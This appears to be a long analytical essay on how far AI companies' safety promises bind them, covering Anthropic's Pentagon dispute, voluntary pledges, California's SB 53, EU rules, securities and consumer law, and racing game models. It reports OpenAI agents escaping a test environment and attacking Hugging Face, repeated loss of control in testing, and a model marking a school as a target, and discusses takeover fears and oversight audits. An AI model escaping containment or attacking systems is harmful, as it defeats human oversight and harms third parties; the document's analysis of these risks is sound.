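In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also rejected Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a later version.

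That risk was enough for the appeals court. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the legal definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that Anthropic had acted without malice, but read the 2018 law as not requiring malice. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law did require it.

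The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

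### What the refusal cost

The most direct loss was small. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200m over two years. Spread evenly, that is $100m a year, less than 2% of the company's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, although government lawyers argued in California that no federal contract had yet ended. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks.

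The threatened loss was much larger. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its Pentagon-related revenue by 50–100%. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin suspended the measures she was reviewing on 26 March, before the full set could have its full effect on Anthropic.

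Anthropic kept some of its government business despite the dispute. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it.

Some investors contacted Anthropic with concerns like those of its customers, though Lin's order gives no details. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., reportedly abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Other investors, including the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, supported Anthropic in court. These investors have social aims of their own, so their support is weak evidence of what ordinary shareholders wanted.

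### Why the valuation cannot settle the question

Investors valued Anthropic at $380bn in a funding round in February 2026, about two weeks before the deadline, and at $965bn in May. The government used the rise to argue that Anthropic had suffered no lasting harm. Lin replied that the increase reflected her injunction, which had restored the earlier situation.

The injunction is only one of the complications. Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast, it had announced Mythos between the two rounds, and the dispute was already in the news before the first. If the refusal lowered the May valuation by 5%, the company would have been worth about $1,016bn without it, and if the refusal raised the valuation by 5%, about $919bn. Either effect would be around $50bn, which is easy to miss in a rise of $585bn.

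The share price is also weak evidence of how the refusal affected investors. Michael said on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing, that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, and Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the shares were sliding at the time. But the Pentagon had used the label since March, so he told investors very little that was new.

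### Why these limits held when the promise to pause did not

| | The two refused uses | The promise to pause |
|---|---|---|
| What tests the promise | A customer demands terms that allow the use | Anthropic finds that a model has crossed a threshold |
| Who can tell whether Anthropic kept it | The customer, and here the press | Mainly Anthropic |
| Cost of keeping it | One customer, plus any retaliation | Possibly years of development |
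| What a less careful rival gains | The contract | A lead in AI |

The limits were narrow enough that everyone could see whether Anthropic had given in. Hegseth gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept his clause. The promise to pause, by contrast, depended on ambiguous tests that Anthropic ran on its own models. In the notation used earlier, q was close to 1 for the refusal. The public ultimatum also raised R, because any change to the limits that week would have looked like surrender.

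This applies only to the contract terms. Neither outsiders nor Anthropic can see whether the military obeys them. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He added that such a use would not have violated the company's limits, so they are easier to keep partly because they rule out little.

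Refusing probably cost Anthropic far less than a pause would have, because a pause could have held back every future product and no court could have limited the damage. But Anthropic could not be sure how much refusing would cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that it expected retaliation to cost $3bn and saw a one-in-five chance that the courts would allow the retaliation. Including the $200m agreement, the expected cost of refusing would have been $800m. Without any prospect of help from the courts, it would have been $3.2bn. Hegseth had made his threats two days before Amodei's final answer, so Anthropic knew it was risking much more than the contract, and the contract's small size cannot fully explain the refusal.

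Rivals mattered less than they would have in a pause, because OpenAI could take the Pentagon's business without gaining much of a technical lead, and Anthropic could keep selling to everyone else. One of Amodei's reasons for refusing was that Anthropic should not itself supply an unreliable product, and the refusal achieved that whatever OpenAI did. It did much less to prevent surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

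Anthropic's staff probably cared as well. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, which suggests the issue mattered to the kind of people Anthropic wants to hire. But some people had also made career decisions because of the promise to pause, so concern about staff doesn't explain why Anthropic treated the two promises differently, and visibility and cost explain it better.

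### Whether it was good marketing

Michael's memorandum justifying the designation accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its "own public relations". A public stand against surveillance may well have appealed to cautious customers and recruits. But a public fight was probably not Anthropic's main aim, because Amodei had defended both limits in private emails since December and kept exchanging draft contracts with Michael after Trump's order.

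A commercial motive would not make the promise worthless, because if customers reward the limits, abandoning them becomes more expensive and R rises. But the reward may disappear once the limits stop setting Anthropic apart. In July OpenAI published principles under which its Pentagon contracts also exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI added that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", which may leave the Pentagon more discretion than Anthropic's terms did.

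Anthropic then tightened its rules, which since 8 October have barred customers from using Claude to build targeting software or weaponise drones, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. In November the evaluation firm Vals AI showed leading models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses. In real satellite photographs of Minab, it marked the school as a target 69% of the time, twice the rate of any other company's model. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards, although marking a picture on request is not autonomous warfare. The company had taken a considerable risk to defend the wording of its contracts, but over the previous year its models had become much more willing to do work that its new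 rules forbid.

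## Pledges to governments, and laws that hold companies to their own policies

The Pentagon could tell at once whether Anthropic had given in, because the dispute concerned two limits in a contract. Most safety promises that AI companies have made to governments are much harder to check. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

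### The White House commitments of 2023

The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made images and sound, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and apply AI to major social problems. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on largely the same issues came into force. Some of the commitments involved outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

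In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what the 16 signatories had done to meet their eight commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for the answers in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

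The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments.

They also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, scored higher than other companies. This is almost the same finding, because the Forum's six members were all among the seven early signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, which suggests that signing early mattered less than being a large company at the frontier, though Inflection is only one case.

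The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and no company passed all three questions on the subject. Only Anthropic described an insider-risk programme. The result fits the earlier argument that companies spend too little on protecting weights, but only weakly supports it because the study measured disclosure, not spending.

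### What public evidence can show

A company that scored zero in this study may still have acted, because a zero means only that the researchers found insufficient public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. They also have good reason to say little about security, since describing their defences in detail would help attackers. Some of the eleven companies mostly build products on other companies' models, so they may own few weights worth stealing. Still, for each of the three security questions, at least one company passed, so some disclosure must be possible.

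High scores can be misleading too. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made images and sound, but many passed only because they made no models that produce either. All 16 passed the question on reporting their models' capabilities, which companies would do anyway to attract customers.

Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company had acted inconsistently elsewhere. OpenAI could so get the highest score in the same year it closed the Superalignment team, though it lost a point on whether it empowered its trust and safety teams.

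The study cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, because nobody scored the same companies before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making such a pledge, explaining what they did to meet each part.

### How much the companies' own frameworks promise

The White House commitments filled three pages. Frontier safety frameworks are usually longer and more detailed. In December 2025, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

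Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, so even Anthropic could improve a great deal by adopting what other companies already do.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best existing practices |
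|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, probably because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries. Banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, whereas nobody has much experience measuring whether an AI model might escape human control. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

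The comparisons are more informative than the absolute scores, since a young industry can be expected to do badly against standards written for nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues assessed documents rather than conduct, so a company could score well and still ignore its own policy. Anthropic's 34% was for an older version of its policy, which still included the promise to pause that the company withdrew two months later.

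They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to describe major steps like pausing development, and that it often isn't clear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A regulator would therefore often struggle to show that a company had broken its own policy.

### California's SB 53

A legislature can make AI safety policies binding by requiring companies to publish and follow them, without writing any safeguards itself. California did this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026.

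Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before releasing a powerful new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks, meaning events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1bn in damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

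The state attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine therefore adds very little to C, the cost of being caught, although an official finding that a company had broken the law would also damage its reputation. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* suggests that the law could also raise C by helping people who sue an AI company after an accident, since they could use its published policy to show a court what reasonable care looks like.

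The law does less to help outsiders notice a breach. Legislators removed a requirement for third-party audits shortly before the bill passed, and Transformer concluded that catching a violation would depend almost entirely on an insider reporting it. So the whistleblower protections probably matter more than the fine. They address the problem that OpenAI's exit agreements had created for departing researchers.

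SB 53 also lets companies rewrite their frameworks, but a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company therefore can't quietly delete a promise that is part of its legal framework, the way Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in 2025. It can still withdraw the promise openly.

The law may also face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*.

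### Two complaints about OpenAI's framework

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such policies, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

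Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's reply that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and had explained its interpretation in the model's safety report. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy.

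OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently, and that the company should have clarified the rule before releasing the new model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

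The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and the complaint has no known outcome. OpenAI's defence shows how much a company gains from writing its own rules. OpenAI could decide what an unclear sentence meant when it released the product, at a time when the stricter reading would have delayed it.

The Midas Project made a second complaint in September 2026. In May, OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for its legal duties. It defines three risk tiers for each of cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control, but none for its fourth category, harmful manipulation. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI again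 said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project objects that the older framework doesn't cover loss of control.

The wording of OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* may help the company. The framework says that OpenAI uses risk tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Stelling and colleagues criticised this kind of discretion. Even if a court found against OpenAI, the fine would depend on how the court counted violations. If three releases each lacked three tiers, the court could count three violations, one per release, and fine OpenAI up to $3m, or count nine, one per missing tier, and fine it up to $9m.

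### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act drops that ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1m and $3m. It gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents, much less time than California allows, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect in January 2027.

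The European Union relies less on what companies choose to write. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, whose safety and security chapter requires them to send a framework to the EU's AI Office. The framework must meet the code's criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain, so a company cannot satisfy the code simply by following a weak policy of its own.

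In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covers threats from employees with access to the model weights. Anthropic can amend that standard whenever its board agrees. But the EU code, which Anthropic has signed and cannot amend, requires a company's security goal to cover insider threats.

The EU's fines can also be much larger than California's. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company earning $68bn a year, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter, the maximum would be about $2bn, or two thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

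The code has its own weaknesses. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, although it still has to comply with the AI Act by other means. Companies send the full framework to the AI Office but need to publish only a summary, so outsiders depend on officials to notice a breach. A company can also adopt much of the required language without much thought, since METR (2025) has released a sample framework, based mainly on the code, with blanks for a developer to fill in.

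In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor that it planned to sign the code, and recommended that the state not duplicate such rules. A single set of rules would save companies work, but duplication has one advantage for the public, because a company that persuades one regulator to relax a rule still has to satisfy the other.

### When investors can sue over a safety statement

Companies were liable for some of their safety statements long before these laws existed. American securities law is strictest about the documents a company files when it sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue if these documents contain a false statement about something that matters to investors, or mislead them by leaving out such a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For a later statement, such as a blog post or an interview, investors generally have to show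 that the company lied or was reckless, and that this caused their losses.

Suppose Anthropic's prospectus had contained a false statement about its safeguards, and its shares had fallen from the $83 offer price to $60 when the truth came out. The company could owe up to about $26bn if every share in the public part of the sale qualified, and less if it proved that something else had caused part of the fall. The case is hypothetical, but it shows why a company's lawyers will worry more about a sentence in a prospectus than about SB 53.

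Whether investors can win a suit over a company's statements depends largely on the wording. Courts call a company's vague praise of itself "puffery" and assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. In 2019, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna over general statements about its integrity and its efforts to obey the law. Statements of opinion are harder to challenge than statements of fact, but under the Supreme Court's 2015 Omnicare decision, a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis.

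| Hypothetical statement | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Puffery, so a claim usually fails |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | An opinion; a claim needs evidence that the company did not believe it, or hid facts that undermined it |
| "We aim to reach SL4 by 2028" | A goal; a claim usually fails if the company believed it and warned of the obstacles |
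| "Two people approve every access to the weights" | A fact; a claim can succeed if it was false and mattered to investors |

Investors have won money over safety claims. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, shareholders of the coal company Massey Energy alleged that it had boasted of safety while publishing misleadingly low accident rates. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265m. The case was much stronger than one based on slogans alone because people can check an accident rate.

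Anthropic's warnings that its mission might reduce profits protect it fairly well from investors who complain that it is too cautious, but they would not protect it if it described safeguards that did not exist. Investors can recover only their own losses, so if a company breaks a safety promise and its shares rise, shareholders have no claim even though the public may be in more danger.

### California's suit over what OpenAI told the public

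Consumer law covers statements that never appear in a prospectus, and state officials can enforce it even if no investor has lost money. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Its Attorney General alleges that they put speed to market ahead of safety while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

The suit that bears most directly on safety commitments came from California on 16 November. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), in a letter from several states, had already criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that the supposedly isolated environment was isolated.

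OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company instead ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes, failed to follow its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

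OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He says in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the company had called the attack a "warning shot". No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

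The state brought its two claims under its unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, not under SB 53. One possible reason is that the Frontier Governance Framework covers models OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" those it uses internally, while the attack came from experimental models. Consumer law covers experimental models too if the company made public statements about its testing. OpenAI may argue that a word like "robust" is puffery, but that will be harder to argue about a claim of constant oversight.

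California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted only 80 incidents, OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation would together owe $400,000. But California courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302m against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation. California also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Such an order could constrain OpenAI far more than a fine, because the company could not amend it on its own.

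### Whether companies will publish less

Punishing companies for breaking published promises also gives them a reason to publish fewer. Suppose a promise is worth $20m to a company in goodwill and recruitment, and the company sees a 10% chance that it will break the promise and be caught. If the penalty is $1m, the company expects to lose only $100,000, so it publishes the promise. Raising the penalty to $500m increases the expected loss to $50m, which is more than the promise is worth, so the company says nothing or publishes a vague aspiration instead. A heavy penalty makes the remaining promises more credible, but the public may learn less about what the company is doing.

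SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring companies to publish their policies, and its fines are small enough that they shouldn't deter any company from doing so. But companies can still put their modest promises in the document that the law enforces and their ambitious ones elsewhere.

Anthropic has kept its plan for complying with SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy from the beginning. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says that the plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and explains how the company protects its weights and responds to incidents. According to the scaling policy, Anthropic wants to keep that policy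 focused on the most important measures, and uses other documents to address legal requirements that go further or differ.

That is a sensible reason, since a legal checklist could easily obscure the few commitments that matter most. The separation also means that a breach of the scaling policy is not automatically a breach of SB 53. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which changed its voluntary policy but did not by itself change the framework it had published under SB 53.

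In the first year of SB 53, Anthropic published two Risk Reports and a roadmap with dated goals, and the second report disclosed an embarrassing gap in its safeguards. This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that legal duties make companies stop talking. It better fits a narrower version, that they make companies promise less. Anthropic disclosed more about what it had done but promised less about what it would do later, and describing the past accurately carries less legal risk than promising to pause in the future. Anthropic also had other reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause, and the threat of a $1m fine probably mattered little.

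OpenAI's timing is more suggestive, because it published its separate legal framework three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document addresses specific regulatory obligations. The new document covers both California's SB 53 and the EU code, so OpenAI might have written it even without the accusation. Either way, critics who find OpenAI departing from the Preparedness Framework will now have more trouble showing that it broke SB 53.

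The separation protects companies only partly. Consumer and securities law apply to anything a company tells the public, and SB 53 itself forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever they appear. Legislators could also reduce the incentive to stay vague by specifying the minimum a policy must cover, as the EU code does. For example, a company required to describe its defence against insiders can't avoid liability by leaving the subject out.

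### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration chose another voluntary pledge instead of a law. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the four layers of checks they agreed to. The companies will monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and unintended access to other systems. An internal team will make sure this monitoring works, an outside auditor will examine it, and each board of directors will review the results.

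President Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They do not seem to be legally binding. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the government's new AI task force a role in enforcing the standards.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired its auditor and announced how it will implement its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

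The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in at least one respect, because outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. How much the auditor will achieve is harder to know. An auditor with good access could raise q, the chance that someone notices a broken promise. It could have tested whether OpenAI's isolated environment was really isolated before Hugging Face found out. It could also confirm, without publishing details that would help a thief, that a company protects its model weights. Several of the zeros in Wang and colleagues' study might then become informative, because a company with good security could prove it safely.

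However, an auditor can only check a company's conduct against a standard, and these auditors are due to be hired a month before the minimum standards take effect. If the companies set those standards low, the auditors may truthfully report that every company meets them. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, who may hesitate to report bad news for fear of losing a client. Financial auditing has the same problem, and in the United States a public regulator has inspected the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal. The announced terms don't provide for such a regulator or require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

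An auditor also cannot stop a release. It can tell the board that a safeguard is missing, but the board decides what to do. At Anthropic, where the founders and the trust each elect three directors, a critical report might give the trust's directors the evidence to insist on a delay. At a company such as Meta, where the founder controls the votes, the founder can replace the directors who receive the report. If the accord carries no penalty and the report is private, a company that ignores the report will lose little unless someone leaks it.

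## Promises that depend on what rivals do

The six companies that signed the White House accord took on the same duties at the same time, so none of them falls behind the other five by keeping its word. OpenAI's pledge of computing power and Anthropic's promise to pause did not bind their rivals, so keeping them could put either company at a disadvantage. A company can protect itself by promising to hold back only if its rivals do.

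By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry wanted a joint arrangement of this kind. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international system that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers included Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the petition's central argument is that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet.

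### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between care and racing, with these invented payoffs:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Company A does better by racing whatever company B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A promises to be careful whatever B does and keeps its word, B races and A gets 0.

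Now suppose A promises to be careful only if B makes the same promise, and that once both have promised, whoever races incurs a penalty. If B refuses, nothing binds A, so both race and get 1, as they would have anyway. If B agrees, each company can keep its promise and get 3, or break it and get 4 minus the penalty. Any penalty above 1 makes keeping the promise the better choice, so neither company ends up with the 0.

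This assumes that every breach is detected. If only half are, a company that cheats expects to bear only half the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 2 to outweigh the gain G, which is 1. If only one breach in ten is detected, the penalty has to exceed 10. In general, it has to exceed 1/q, where q is the probability that a breach is detected.

The companies may not need anyone to collect a fine. If they play the game every year and a breach ends the agreement for good, a company that cheats gains 1 that year but loses 2 in every later year, because both companies then race and get 1 each instead of 3. This deters cheating only if the later years still matter to the company. A company that expected AI to turn one year's lead into a permanent one would have little to fear from the end of the agreement.

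### An evolutionary model of commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this problem with a population of developers who copy whichever strategies do well. The developers race in pairs, over many rounds, for a prize much larger than anything they earn on the way. Safe developers pay a cost in every round, while unsafe ones avoid it and move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out all their gains.

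In the main example, unsafe developers are 50% faster and compete for a prize of 10,000 over about 100 rounds. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the model's formulas give these average payoffs per round to the developer named on the left:

| | Other developer is safe | Other developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

The payoffs have the same order as in the simple game, so this is also a prisoner's dilemma. It stops being one if the chance of disaster is much lower or much higher. At this speed, when the chance is below about 33%, developers earn more as a group by being unsafe, and they learn to be unsafe. Above about 78%, they learn to be safe without any help. Between those thresholds, they would all earn more by being safe but end up unsafe.

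Punishing every unsafe developer helps in the middle range of risk, but in the low range it discourages risk-taking that pays off, and a regulator often can't tell early on how dangerous a technology is. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to commit themselves to safety. If both members of a pair commit, any developer that cheats is slowed down as punishment, either by its partner, which also loses some speed, or by an outside institution. Developers who openly refuse to commit are not punished.

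Han and colleagues found that such commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in every range of a short race, and made developers safer in the middle range than punishment alone did. This is probably mainly because committed developers act safely only with partners who have also committed, and race against everyone else. A developer that refuses to commit therefore earns 38.5 against them, rather than the 76.2 it would earn if they acted safely. Two committed developers who keep their word earn 51 each, less any cost of making the commitment.

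Han and colleagues count only what developers earn, though, so in their model a disaster ruins the reckless company and harms nobody else. The public might want caution even where the model favours speed. They also assume that somebody can detect a company that cheats and slow it down, but no AI company has that power over another.

### Clauses about competitors

Companies had already made their own policies depend on what rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

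Anthropic's old escape clause worked similarly, but under its current policy the company mostly waits for rivals to adopt stronger safeguards before doing so itself. According to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

Two companies that each promise to stay careful until the other races can both stay careful indefinitely. But if each promises only to become careful once the other does, both can race indefinitely without breaking their promises. Anthropic's promise is of the second kind. It better protects the company from the game's payoff of 0 for being careful while a rival races, but another company has to become careful first.

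OpenAI's clause has a different weakness, which is that OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. The clause also depends on the rival's release, which anyone can see. OpenAI's conditions for using the clause make it harder to retreat quietly, but they would not stop the company from concluding, in good faith or not, that a competitor had been careless.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

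Amodei proposed a more ambitious arrangement on 12 September 2026. In the first of his two essays on pacing, he argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the danger.

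Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that the second step needed cooperation across the industry and the third needed it worldwide.

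Anthropic had set a similar condition in June, when it said in its report *When AI builds itself* that it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It told investors much the same in its October prospectus. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but will not carry out the rest of the pacing plan alone. The company also warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

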